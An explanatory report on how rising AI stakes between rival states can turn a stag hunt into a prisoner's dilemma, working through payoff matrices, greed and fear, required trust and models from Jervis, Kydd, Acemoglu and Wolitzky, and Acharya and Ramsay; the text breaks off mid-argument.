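# How rising AI stakes can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma

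## The stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs called greed and fear

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In both, two parties would gain from cooperating with each other but may fail to do so, for different reasons. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each party prefers to cooperate if its partner does, and holds back only if it expects the partner to hold back.

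Students of international politics have long applied the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to arms races, and some now apply them to artificial intelligence. In the AI version, two rival states are developing advanced AI, and each can restrain, which means holding development to an agreed or safer pace, or race, which means pushing ahead as fast as possible. Analysts disagree over which game the United States and China are in. The answer matters for policy because both sides would want to keep an agreement in a stag hunt but break it in a prisoner's dilemma. The game may also change over time, because the payoffs shift as AI becomes more valuable and more dangerous, and a large enough shift turns one game into the other.

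### Four outcomes, four payoffs

Two states with two choices each can end up in four situations. A payoff is a number for how much a state values one of them, all things considered. Researchers label the four payoffs with letters that they took from the prisoner's dilemma:

- R, the "reward": both states restrain.
- T, the "temptation": the state races while its rival restrains.
- P, the "punishment": both states race.
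- S, the "sucker's payoff": the state restrains while its rival races.

In this example, R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Each cell below lists state A's payoff first and state B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are invented, and for now only their order matters. A state that races past a restrained rival gets 3, less than the 4 it would get from mutual restraint. That could be true of AI if racing brings a serious risk of accident, so that a lead is worth less than a safe pace on both sides.

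A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of choices from which neither state gains by changing its own choice alone. The matrix has two equilibria. If both states restrain, a state that switches to racing drops from 4 to 3. If both race, a state that switches to restraint drops from 2 to 0. The outcomes in which only one state races are not equilibria, because the restrained state could go from 0 to 2 by racing, and the racing state could go from 3 to 4 by restraining.

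This is a stag hunt. Both states prefer the same equilibrium but can get stuck in the other one. Each state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, and the sizes of the payoffs determine how confident it must be that the rival will hold back before it should do the same.

Now raise T from 3 to 5 and leave everything else alone.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
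| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A either way, so it strictly dominates restraint. The same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is the mutual race, which gives each state 2, although mutual restraint would give each 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, defined by the order T > R > P > S.

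The two games also differ in what a state has to know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument for defection requires only that each player know its own payoffs. A state in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore ignore its rival's intentions, at least if the game happens once. In a stag hunt, a state has to guess what its rival will do, and the rival's choice depends on its own guess about the first state.

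A race can occur even if only one state is tempted to exploit the other's restraint. Suppose A's T rises to 5 while B's stays at 3. A now races whatever B does. B would still like mutual restraint best, but if it understands A's position, it expects A to race. B then races too, because racing gives it 2 and restraint gives it 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma, because it depends on one player knowing the other's payoffs and trusting the other to act on them. So a state with no wish to exploit its rival can end up in a race because the rival wishes to exploit it, or because it wrongly believes the rival does.

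The prisoner's dilemma is a newer idea than the stag hunt. It is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. It interested them as a counterexample to the view that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess, to explain the game to psychologists.

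### Rousseau's hunters

The stag hunt goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In the version the political scientist Robert Jervis gives in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), a group of men will all eat well if they cooperate to trap a stag. If one of them leaves his post to chase a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others get nothing.

Jervis lists reasons a hunter might leave even though everyone's first choice is the stag, and none of them is greed. Another hunter may not understand the situation, may be unable to control himself when he sees a rabbit, or may suspect that a third member of the group is unreliable. Voicing that suspicion makes things worse, because it gives the others grounds to expect the man who voiced it to leave, and so more reason to leave themselves.

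Jervis ranks the international counterparts in the same order. A state likes mutual disarmament best, then being armed while others are disarmed, then an arms competition with a high risk of war, and last being disarmed while others are armed. This ranking is R > T > P > S, as in the first matrix above.

In the simplest version, a man who hunts hare gets the same meal whatever the others do, so T equals P. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms allows a variation in which hunting hare yields a little more when the other man hunts stag, because there is then no competition for the hares. He still calls this a stag hunt because the tension between risk and mutual benefit is the same. The matrix with T = 3 and P = 2 is a stag hunt in this wider sense. The game is also called the assurance game because each player lacks assurance about what the other will do.

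### Greed and fear

Going from the first matrix to the second changed a single payoff, and the effect came entirely from T passing R. Two differences capture what matters here:

greed = T − R

fear = P − S

Greed is what a state gains by racing when its rival restrains. Fear is the loss it avoids by racing when its rival races. In the first matrix, greed is 3 − 4 = −1 and fear is 2 − 0 = 2. In the second, greed is 5 − 4 = 1 and fear is still 2.

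In *Sex Differences in Cooperation*, the sociologist Brent Simpson and the psychologist Mark Van Vugt distinguish greed from fear by the case a player considers. Greed concerns how to respond in the best case, when the other player cooperates, and fear concerns how to respond in the worst case, when the other defects. In their account, greed bears on a player's own trustworthiness, and fear on whether the player trusts the other.

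In *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) explicitly use "greed" and "fear" to mean differences in payoffs, not thoughts or feelings. A state's payoffs include whatever its government values, so a government that would race past a restrained rival for high-minded reasons, such as a sincere belief that the world would be safer with its own side ahead, still has positive greed in this sense.

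The terms "greed" and "fear" seem to come from the psychologist Clyde Coombs (1973), in *A reparameterization of the prisoner's dilemma game*. Coombs treated the game as a conflict within one person deciding whether to take a risk. He described it with a risk parameter and an inducement to accept the risk, which he said can sometimes be interpreted as fear and greed respectively. He assumed that the other player's benevolence or hostility affects only the risk parameter. Similarly, news that a rival state is hostile makes its restraint seem less likely, which gives the fear term more weight in the decision, but it doesn't change the gain from racing past a rival that does restrain itself.

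The signs of the two differences are enough to sort the standard games, as *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (Valencia-Romero and Grogan, 2024) explains. The last column below gives payoffs for each game, changing the first matrix as little as possible.

| Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Game | Equilibria | First matrix, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | prisoner's dilemma, if R > P | both race | T = 5 |
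| positive | positive | deadlock, if P > R | both race | T = 5, P = 4.5 |
| negative | positive | stag hunt | both restrain, or both race | no change |
| positive | negative | chicken | one races, the other restrains | T = 5, P = −1 |
| negative | negative | harmony | both restrain | P = −1 |

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A collision is the worst result for both, so a driver who is sure the other won't swerve should swerve. In harmony, restraint is best whatever the rival does, so there is no problem to solve. Deadlock has the same equilibrium as the prisoner's dilemma, but both states prefer the race to mutual restraint, so neither would want a diplomatic agreement to hold back. Every game in the table except deadlock has R > P.

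A single measure of how hard it is to cooperate would miss some of this. The best known is Anatol Rapoport's K-index, (R − P) / (T − S), with higher values meaning that cooperation is easier. Kitts and colleagues point out that the index treats greed and fear as interchangeable. This can mislead when the index is used outside the prisoner's dilemma. In the first matrix, K is 2/3. Raising T by 2 lowers K to 2/5, and so does lowering S by 2 instead. But the higher T produces a prisoner's dilemma, while the lower S leaves a stag hunt in which mutual restraint is still an equilibrium.

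### Other definitions of fear

Not everyone uses the words this way, and some of the differences can reverse a result.

The mildest variation is in scale. *Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn et al., 2001) normalizes greed and fear by dividing each difference by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. In the first matrix this gap is 4, so fear is 0.5 and greed is −0.25. Once T is 5 the gap is 5, so greed becomes 0.2 and fear drops to 0.4, although P and S are unchanged. Normalizing never changes the signs, so the table above still holds. But someone who reads that fear fell should check whether the loss itself got smaller or the range of payoffs got wider.

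In *The Effects of Greed and Fear in Symmetric and Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemmas*, Kim, Ullrich and Krueger (2018) define fear as R − P, which differs in substance from the P − S used here. They trace the terms from Coombs through a 1986 paper by Dawes and coauthors. Their game is the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough and anyone who volunteers receives R whatever the other player does. S therefore equals R, so their fear is P − S with the sign reversed. In one of their experiments, volunteering paid $20, and the researchers raised the payoff when nobody volunteers from $10 to $15. They describe this as a reduction in fear, but by the definition used here fear rose from −10 to −5. Both descriptions imply that people should volunteer less, because Kim and colleagues treat fear as a motive to cooperate, while P − S measures a motive to defect.

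In an aside, Kitts and colleagues mistakenly call the stag hunt a game without fear. By their own definitions, it lacks greed, not fear.

### Jervis on the four payoffs

Jervis wrote CC, DC, DD and CD for the outcomes that yield R, T, P and S, and asked how a change in each would affect the chance that two states cooperate. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when R or S rises, when T or P falls, and when each side more strongly expects the other to cooperate. Jervis did not use greed and fear as technical terms, but in that vocabulary a higher R or a lower T reduces greed, and a higher S or a lower P reduces fear.

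Of the four, Jervis gave the most weight to the cost of CD, meaning a low S. He wrote that it "most strongly drives the security dilemma", in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Someone who will starve if he doesn't eat today is likely to go after the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions highly. States that a rival could easily destroy are in a similar position. Jervis illustrates this with the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides in effect disagreed about S. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough for it to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Russians got the bomb first.

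A tolerable S reduces what a state risks by showing restraint. Jervis notes that it also lets the state wait to see what its rival does before choosing, because the state can survive the rival's cheating. This fits Simpson and Van Vugt's observation that when players move in turn, the first mover faces fear and the second faces only greed. A state resilient enough to move second has no need to race as a precaution, so its choice depends on whether it would rather exploit a restrained rival or show restraint too.

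However, a low S creates fear only if P is higher. If a mutual race would be as ruinous as falling behind alone, racing offers no protection. Jervis argues that when DD is very harmful, states have a reason to cooperate and to hold off on assuming the worst. In his view, the best situation is one where a state loses little if others cheat but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation collapses.

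He also warns that if P becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game turns into chicken, and each side then tries to convince the other that it won't back down. By the sign table, this is true only if greed is positive, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If greed is negative, pushing P below S turns a stag hunt into harmony. An increasingly frightening race could therefore lead to brinkmanship or to easy agreement, depending on whether T is above R.

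Jervis argues that the temptation to defect, T, is weak when a military advantage does not translate into a political one, or when the state does not much want what it could take. A high R also has a drawback, because a state that visibly depends on cooperation gives its partners leverage. De Gaulle, for example, got his way by threatening to break up the Common Market, which the other members valued too much to lose.

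One of his footnotes shows how easily R can be left out of an analysis. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain built alone (T), it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia built alone (S), Britain would be much worse off. If both built (P), each would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build (R), which, as Jervis says, strongly biased the analysis. Without R to compare with T, nobody could work out whether Britain had any reason to build if Russia did not.

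### What "higher stakes" could mean

The common claim that AI raises the stakes between rival states does not settle which game they are playing. If AI multiplies every payoff in the first matrix by ten, then R = 40, T = 30, P = 20 and S = 0, so greed is −10 and fear is 20. Far more is at risk, but the game is still a stag hunt because the order of the payoffs and the ratios between their differences have not changed.

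Higher stakes change the game only if the payoffs move unevenly. If AI gives a lone winner more power, T goes up. If it leaves a state that falls behind more exposed, S goes down. If hasty development threatens both states with disaster, P goes down, and T probably does too, since a state that races alone is still developing AI hastily. If safely developed AI would bring large benefits to everyone, R goes up. All of these changes are commonly called higher stakes, but they affect restraint differently. To tell how rising stakes affect restraint, we need to know which of the four payoffs moves and how far it moves relative to the other three.

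## What happens when the reward for exploiting a rival grows

As the example above showed, two states in a stag hunt stay in one if AI multiplies all their payoffs by ten. The confidence each state needs in the other before restraint is worth choosing doesn't change either. To see why, let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint then has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and racing has an expected payoff of pT + (1 − p)P. In a stag hunt, restraint is at least as good as racing once p reaches

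required trust = fear / (fear + R − T)

In the first matrix, where T = 3, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, required trust is 2 / (2 + 1), or two thirds. Multiplying every payoff by ten gives 20 / (20 + 10), which is still two thirds.

The multiplier doesn't have to be the same for both states. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* that multiplying each player's payoffs by that player's own positive factor leaves the equilibria unchanged. If AI came to matter ten times as much to one state and twice as much to the other, they would still be in a stag hunt.

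The equilibria also stay the same if a player's payoffs shift by an amount that depends only on what the rival does. Suppose a racing rival harms a state equally whether or not that state races. P and S then fall by the same amount, so fear stays the same. Such a shift can still affect whether the states regret the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, suppose a racing rival produces spillover benefits worth 3 to the other state. P becomes 5 and S becomes 3. Both states still race, but they now prefer that to mutual restraint, so the game is deadlock.

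Using these two facts, Marris and colleagues reduce the eight payoffs of a two-by-two game to two numbers, one for each player. In this report's terms, each number describes how large a state's greed is relative to its fear. Rising stakes can change the equilibria only if they change that relationship for at least one state.

A government may not value ten times the wealth or military power ten times as much, so the payoffs could change by different proportions even if all the material stakes rise by the same proportion.

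### When greed passes zero

Once T rises above R, a state gains by racing against a restrained rival, so mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium. As long as R > P > S still holds, a stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma exactly when greed (T − R) rises above zero. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026), a study of cooperation among players on a grid, also distinguishes the two games only by the sign of T − R, since S is below P in both.

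If T equals R, a state neither gains nor loses by racing against a restrained rival. Mutual restraint is still technically an equilibrium, but required trust is fear / fear, or 100%, so any doubt about the rival's restraint makes racing the better choice.

Past that point, more greed makes no difference if the states play only once. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and it gives each state P, which doesn't depend on T. The size of greed matters again when the game is repeated, because repetition can sustain restraint even when greed is positive. The shift from stag hunt to prisoner's dilemma makes no difference to states that are already racing, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both games.

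### A benefit that does not grow with the stakes

Even if AI makes both T and R larger, T can overtake R if it grows faster. Let k stand for the stakes, and suppose that T = 3k, R = 2 + 2k, P = 2 and S = 0. Greed (T − R) is then k − 2, so T exceeds R once k is above 2.

| Stakes | T | R | P | S | Greed | Required trust | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 67% | stag hunt |
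| k = 1.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 80% | stag hunt |
| k = 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% | boundary |
| k = 3 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | no level is enough | prisoner's dilemma |

Mutual restraint becomes more valuable to each state all the way down the table, rising from 4 to 8. But at k = 3 it is no longer an equilibrium, and two states that choose their best options get 2 each. Each state's loss from failing to cooperate, R − P, has tripled from 2 to 6. The trust required for restraint also rises well before the game changes, so restraint could break down while the states are still in a stag hunt.

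This happens because a state that races past a restrained rival gets 3 for every unit of stakes, while mutual restraint (R) gives each state 2 per unit plus a fixed bonus of 2. The bonus makes up the difference only when the stakes are low.

The bonus would be any benefit of restraint that would not grow if AI became more powerful. Examples might include trade and scientific exchange in unrelated fields, a reputation for keeping agreements, and avoiding a fixed treaty penalty. Other benefits do grow with the stakes, such as a share of what safely developed AI produces and a lower risk of an accident whose damage would increase with the power of the technology. If the whole benefit of restraint grew this way, so that R = 4k, greed would be −k and higher stakes would move the game further from a prisoner's dilemma.

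A larger fixed bonus only delays the shift to a prisoner's dilemma. If the bonus were 4 instead of 2, greed would reach zero at k = 4 instead of k = 2. As long as each increase in the stakes raises T more than R, a large enough increase will outweigh any fixed bonus. P and S don't affect when this happens, provided R > P > S still holds, because neither appears in the formula for greed.

### Neighbours on the map of games

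Only the order of the payoffs distinguishes the two games, so we can replace the numbers with ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In a stag hunt, R is 4, T is 3, P is 2 and S is 1. The only difference in a prisoner's dilemma is that R and T swap ranks, so T is 4 and R is 3.

In a 2005 book, Robinson and Goforth used swaps like this one to map all two-by-two games, and they presented the map as a "periodic table". Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 combinations. Many of these are the same game with the rows or columns reordered, and removing the duplicates leaves 144. Neighboring games on the map differ by one swap.

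In *From Tragedy to Win-win*, Bruns (2018) uses the map to study how people can change the game they are in. Swapping the top two payoffs for both players turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Swapping the bottom two turns a prisoner's dilemma into chicken, or a stag hunt into harmony, which Bruns calls concord. The top swap reverses the sign of greed, and the bottom swap reverses the sign of fear.

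The map also includes intermediate games, in which the swap has happened for only one player. If one state has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and the other has those of a stag hunt, the mutual race is already the only equilibrium, as in the earlier example where only A's T rose to 5. Mutual restraint is easier to lose than to regain, because it stops being an equilibrium once either state's greed turns positive and becomes one again only when both states' greed is negative.

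Bruns writes that stag hunts can "decay" into prisoner's dilemmas when cooperation becomes less rewarding or penalties become weaker. But payoff ranks can't show how close a particular stag hunt is to becoming a prisoner's dilemma. The ranks are the same at k = 1 and k = 1.9, while the required trust rises from 67% to 95%.

### When cooperation raises the temptation to defect

In the example with k, the stakes rise for reasons outside the game. They can also rise because the players are cooperating. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, studied this with a model from evolutionary biology.

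The simulations used populations of 100 players who meet in pairs and play a game with infinitely many rounds. In each round, a player can give up a payoff c so that the other player gains b. This makes R = b − c, T = b, P = 0 and S = −c, which is a prisoner's dilemma when b > c > 0. Each player's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Players tend to copy others who score higher, and random mutations introduce new strategies.

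When only strategies could evolve, cooperation became common. Stewart and Plotkin then let the payoffs mutate too, assuming that a higher benefit (b) comes with a higher cost (c). In their main simulations, the players started with b = 3 and c = 1, and b rose by 1.25 for every 1 that c rose. Since most players were cooperating, mutations that increased b − c spread. But these mutations increased T more than R. When c reaches 5, for example, b is 8, so R has risen from 2 to 3 and T from 3 to 8. Defection took over, and the average payoff often fell even though the payoff for mutual cooperation had risen.

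The collapse happens because fewer cooperative strategies can keep mutants from spreading as the ratio of b to c falls. For example, a strategy that still cooperates 20% of the time after being exploited can do so at the starting ratio of 3, however often it returns to cooperation after both players defect. At a ratio of 1.6 (b = 8, c = 5), it has to return to cooperation less than 48% of the time after mutual defection, or a mutant can do better against it and spread.

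In the university's press release, *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014), Stewart said that "with higher and higher payoffs at stake, the temptation to defect also rises." That is true only if the payoffs grow unevenly. When he and Plotkin let b increase and held c fixed, cooperation survived. T and R then rise by the same amount, so greed, which equals c in this game, doesn't change. Fear also equals c, so the simulations can't show which of the two caused the collapse.

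I would be a mistake to read this as a stag hunt turning into a prisoner's dilemma.

Greed was positive from the start, and repetition sustained cooperation. The game also differs from the situation of two governments in many other ways. The players can't foresee that a change that benefits them now will undermine cooperation later, whereas governments can at least try to. The game never ends, but a state that gained a decisive lead in AI might not face another round. Mutations change one player's payoffs at a time, while a new technology may change both states' payoffs at once.

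Payoffs that change in response to behaviour can also help cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) presents a later model in which players' current actions affect which game they play next. In this model, such transitions can greatly reduce the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation to evolve.

### What could make T outgrow R in AI

A decisive military advantage is the most obvious candidate for raising T, the payoff from exploiting a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that develops powerful AI, gains such an advantage and then chooses whether to use it against its rival's sovereignty. The advantage raises T a lot for a state that wants to dominate its rival, and much less for one that doesn't. The rival may not be able to tell which kind of state it faces, and may attack first rather than risk being dominated.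 The prospect of such an attack would lower T, because a state that raced ahead might have to fight a war before it could benefit from its lead.

A lead is also worth more if it is permanent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the first state to deploy it takes nearly all the economic value. If two restrained states would split that value, any increase in the value adds more to T than to R, as in the example with k.

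Greed can even grow while T is falling. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W depends partly on how quickly winning turns into military power. Suppose the states are evenly matched, racing carries the 15% risk of catastrophe that the paper assumes, and a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. With the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, its formulas give these payoffs:

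| Winner's advantage | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.41 | stag hunt |
| W = 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | prisoner's dilemma |

As the cost of losing rises, every payoff falls, but the payoff from a mutual pause (R) falls further than the payoff from racing against a paused rival (T). In this model, the contest continues even if both states pause, so each still has a 50% chance of losing. A state that races against a paused rival cuts that chance to about 18%, so a higher cost of losing lowers its payoff by less. Greed (T − R) becomes positive when W is about 0.77.

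Secrecy can have a similar effect. Suppose a restrained state has a probability d of noticing in time that its rival is racing. If it notices, it races too, and both get P. The rival can then expect (1 − d)T + dP from breaking the agreement. At k = 3 this is 9 − 7d, which is less than R if d is above one in seven, so even a modest chance of detection would make mutual restraint an equilibrium again. At k = 10, d would have to be above two in seven. A state that can hide a capability until it is ready to use it brings d close to zero, so it can expect nearly the full T. Bruns, writing about fisheries, pastures and other shared resources, includes violations becoming harder to detect among the reasons a stag hunt can decay.

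People disagree about whether AI offers a prize that a lone racer could seize and keep. The answer affects whether rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to test AI systems, a defence minister is negotiating with a rival over autonomous weapons. *GT-HarmBench* stipulates that the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival holds back, because this brings "a decisive edge in the air", and labels the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the minister ranked a mutual limit first and left the other outcomes in the same order, the negotiation would be a stag hunt.

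### The way back to a stag hunt

A prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when R becomes greater than T for both states while P stays above S. A penalty for racing alone can do this if it is larger than greed. In the example with k, the penalty would have to exceed 1 at k = 3 and 8 at k = 10, so one that was big enough when the states signed an agreement could become too small as AI advanced. A shared accident cost can also reduce greed if racing alone makes an accident more likely than mutual restraint does.

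The state that is behind may be harder to persuade to pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard must see more harm in losing control of AI than the frontrunner must before it will match a rival's pause, because racing improves the laggard's chances of winning proportionally more. At some levels of perceived harm, the frontrunner would pause but the laggard would still race.

Beliefs can also shift the payoffs, because a government acts on what it thinks each outcome is worth. Bruns cites a study of climate negotiations by DeCanio and Fremstad, who concluded that which game countries are playing depends mainly on how large they judge the climate risk to be. New evidence about the dangers of AI could similarly lower a government's estimate of T without any change in the technology.

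The states may keep racing even if greed turns negative again. Suppose k rises from 1 to 3, where both states race, and then drops back to 1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria, and the states are already racing. To choose restraint, each state would need to be at least two-thirds confident that its rival will do the same, but the rival's most recent choice was to race.

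## What happens when the loss from being exploited grows

Two states can remain in a stag hunt however large fear (P − S) grows, but each will need more and more confidence that its rival will show restraint before restraint is worth choosing. By contrast, mutual restraint stops being an equilibrium once greed passes zero.

The formula for required trust shows how much more. With p again as the probability that the rival restrains, setting the expected payoffs of restraint and racing equal gives

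p(R − T) = (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is what a state gains from restraint if its rival also restrains, times the chance of that. The right side is what it loses from restraint if the rival races, times the chance of that. Solving for p gives required trust, or p* for short:

p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

In a stag hunt R − T is positive, so the denominator is always bigger than the numerator and p* is always below 1. With R = 4, T = 3 and P = 2, a falling S has this effect:

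| S | Fear | Required trust (p*) | Highest acceptable chance that the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| −7 | 9 | 9/10 | 1/10 |

If S fell to −97, the required trust would rise to 99%. But mutual restraint would still be an equilibrium, and both states would still prefer it to every other outcome.

Near the boundary between the two games, changes in T affect required trust much more than changes in S. Starting from the matrix with S = 0, raising T from 3 to 3.9 lifts required trust from 67% to about 95%. If T stayed at 3, S would have to fall to −18 to have the same effect. Raising T by slightly more than another 0.1 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, which no fall in S can do.

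### Risk dominance

At S = 1, required trust is exactly one half. This is also the threshold for risk dominance, a concept that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed. According to lecture notes from MIT, a strategy in a symmetric two-by-two game is risk dominant if it is the best reply to a player who is equally likely to choose either option. Against such a rival, racing is worth 2.5 on average in every row of the table, while restraint is worth 2.75 when S is 1.5 but only 2 when S is 0. The risk-dominant strategy therefore switches from restraint to racing when S falls below 1.

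One state may be more exposed than the other. According to lecture slides from the University of Tokyo, when payoffs are unequal, cooperation is risk dominant if the two players' required trust adds up to less than 100%. Suppose state A is well protected, with S = 1.5, and needs only about 33% trust in B. If B's S is 0.5, B needs 60% trust in A, the total is about 93%, and restraint is risk dominant. If B's S is −7, B needs 90%, the total is about 123%, and racing is risk dominant for both states, even though A is well protected.

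Risk dominance matters because small doubts can push states towards the risk-dominant choice, as shown below. It isn't enough to predict what states will do, since two states can both show restraint even when racing is risk dominant, if each is confident that the other will too.

### A rival that might race whatever happens

The simplest reason for doubt is that a state doesn't know its rival's payoffs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) model this in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* with two types of state. A normal state has the payoffs of a stag hunt. A bad state always races, as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's.

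If normal states restrain, the chance that a rival restrains is the chance that it is normal. A normal state should therefore restrain only if the chance of a bad rival is no more than 1 − p*. The last column of the table shows this limit, which falls from 2/3 to 1/10 as S falls from 1.5 to −7. A government that sees a 15% chance of a bad rival would restrain at S = 0 but race at S = −7, even though its estimate of the rival is the same.

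One suspicious state is enough to end restraint. If A thinks B is too likely to be bad, A races. B knows what A believes, so B races too, even if both are normal. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that peace requires mutual trust. Even then, the states have to coordinate on restraint.

Having one state move first and the other respond can help. If the second state answers racing with racing, the first can't gain by exploiting it, so T drops out of the first state's decision. Racing then gives the first state P for certain, while restraint gives it either R or S. At S = 0, the first state can accept up to a 1/2 chance of a bad rival, compared with 1/3 when both move at once. At S = −7, it can accept about 18%, compared with 10%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a version in which the second state may mistake restraint for racing.

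Mistakes reduce the advantage of moving in turn. The advantage disappears once the second state misreads restraint one time in four at S = 0, or one time in eleven at S = −7. So as the loss from being exploited grows, states can tolerate fewer misreadings as well as fewer bad rivals, and better verification becomes more valuable.

### Kydd's account of trust

The two-type model builds on the work of the political scientist Andrew Kydd, especially his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* that Kydd defines trust as a state's belief about how likely its rival is to be benign, meaning that the rival would rather reciprocate cooperation than exploit it. In payoff terms, trust is the probability that the rival's greed is negative.

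This is a belief about the rival's preferences, while required trust concerns its behaviour. The two probabilities are the same only if every benign state restrains itself. A government could be certain that its rival does not want to exploit it and still expect the rival to race, because the rival may doubt the government's preferences.

In Kydd's one-shot model, "tragic" spirals, in which benign states end up in conflict with each other, are likely to be a small share of the conflicts we observe, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this need not hold when states interact repeatedly, because conflict between normal states can remain fairly likely even when misperceptions are very rare.

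He also argued that benign states can build trust from almost nothing by starting with something small. In his model, the states play two rounds, and the first has lower stakes. Yoder and Haynes illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | Both restrain (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Restrain alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign state | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hostile state | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

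A benign state's required trust is one half, so if each state thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other is benign, neither will restrain in a single round. Adding a first round with all payoffs scaled down can change this. If the stakes in that round are between 40% and about 67% of those in the main round, benign states will restrain in it and hostile states won't. Restraint then proves that a state is benign, so two benign states can restrain in the main round. If the first-round stakes are smaller, a hostile state will also restrain, giving up a small prize so that it can take a bigger one later. Restraint becomes too risky for a benign state if the stakes are larger.

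There is a workable first step for any level of trust above zero, but the range of stakes that works depends on fear. If S is −9 instead of −1, by the same calculation, the first round's stakes must be between about 5.4% and 5.7% of the main round's. A government would need implausibly good knowledge of its own and its rival's payoffs to choose stakes within a range that narrow. So growing fear doesn't rule out reassurance in Kydd's model, but it probably makes reassurance much harder in practice.

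A first step that is too small can fail to screen out a hostile state. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, cite the 1935 naval accord, which limited Germany's fleet to 35% of Britain's. The British found Hitler's real military strength hard to assess but decided that trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler, however, was signing treaties he didn't intend to respect.

When Yoder and Haynes had people play Kydd's game in a laboratory, the signals worked in the direction he predicted, but players cooperated much less often than his model implies. Low initial trust also reduced cooperation more than the model predicts.

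### How small doubts can unravel restraint

So far, restraint has failed only when the chance of a bad rival was fairly large. It can also fail when both states are almost certain they are in a stag hunt.

In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) look at two states that are unsure whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Which game they are in depends on military technology, and each state makes a private estimate that can be slightly wrong. Governments that didn't know how much an AI lead would be worth would be in a similar position.

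Suppose the stag hunt has the payoffs of the first matrix, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, so that required trust is two thirds. Put the true situation on a scale where anything above zero is a stag hunt and anything else is a prisoner's dilemma. Estimates are off by at most 1 point, and each state thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere within 1 point of its own. In one of Acharya and Ramsay's examples, the argument then goes as follows:

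1. A state with an estimate of −1 or lower knows it is in a prisoner's dilemma, because its error can't be larger than 1. It races.
2. A state with a slightly higher estimate has to consider that its rival's estimate may be −1 or lower. It must be two-thirds sure that this isn't so, which takes an estimate of at least −2/3. Any state below −2/3 therefore races.
3. Both states can work this out. A state must now be two-thirds sure that its rival's estimate is at least −2/3, and this takes an estimate of at least −1/3.
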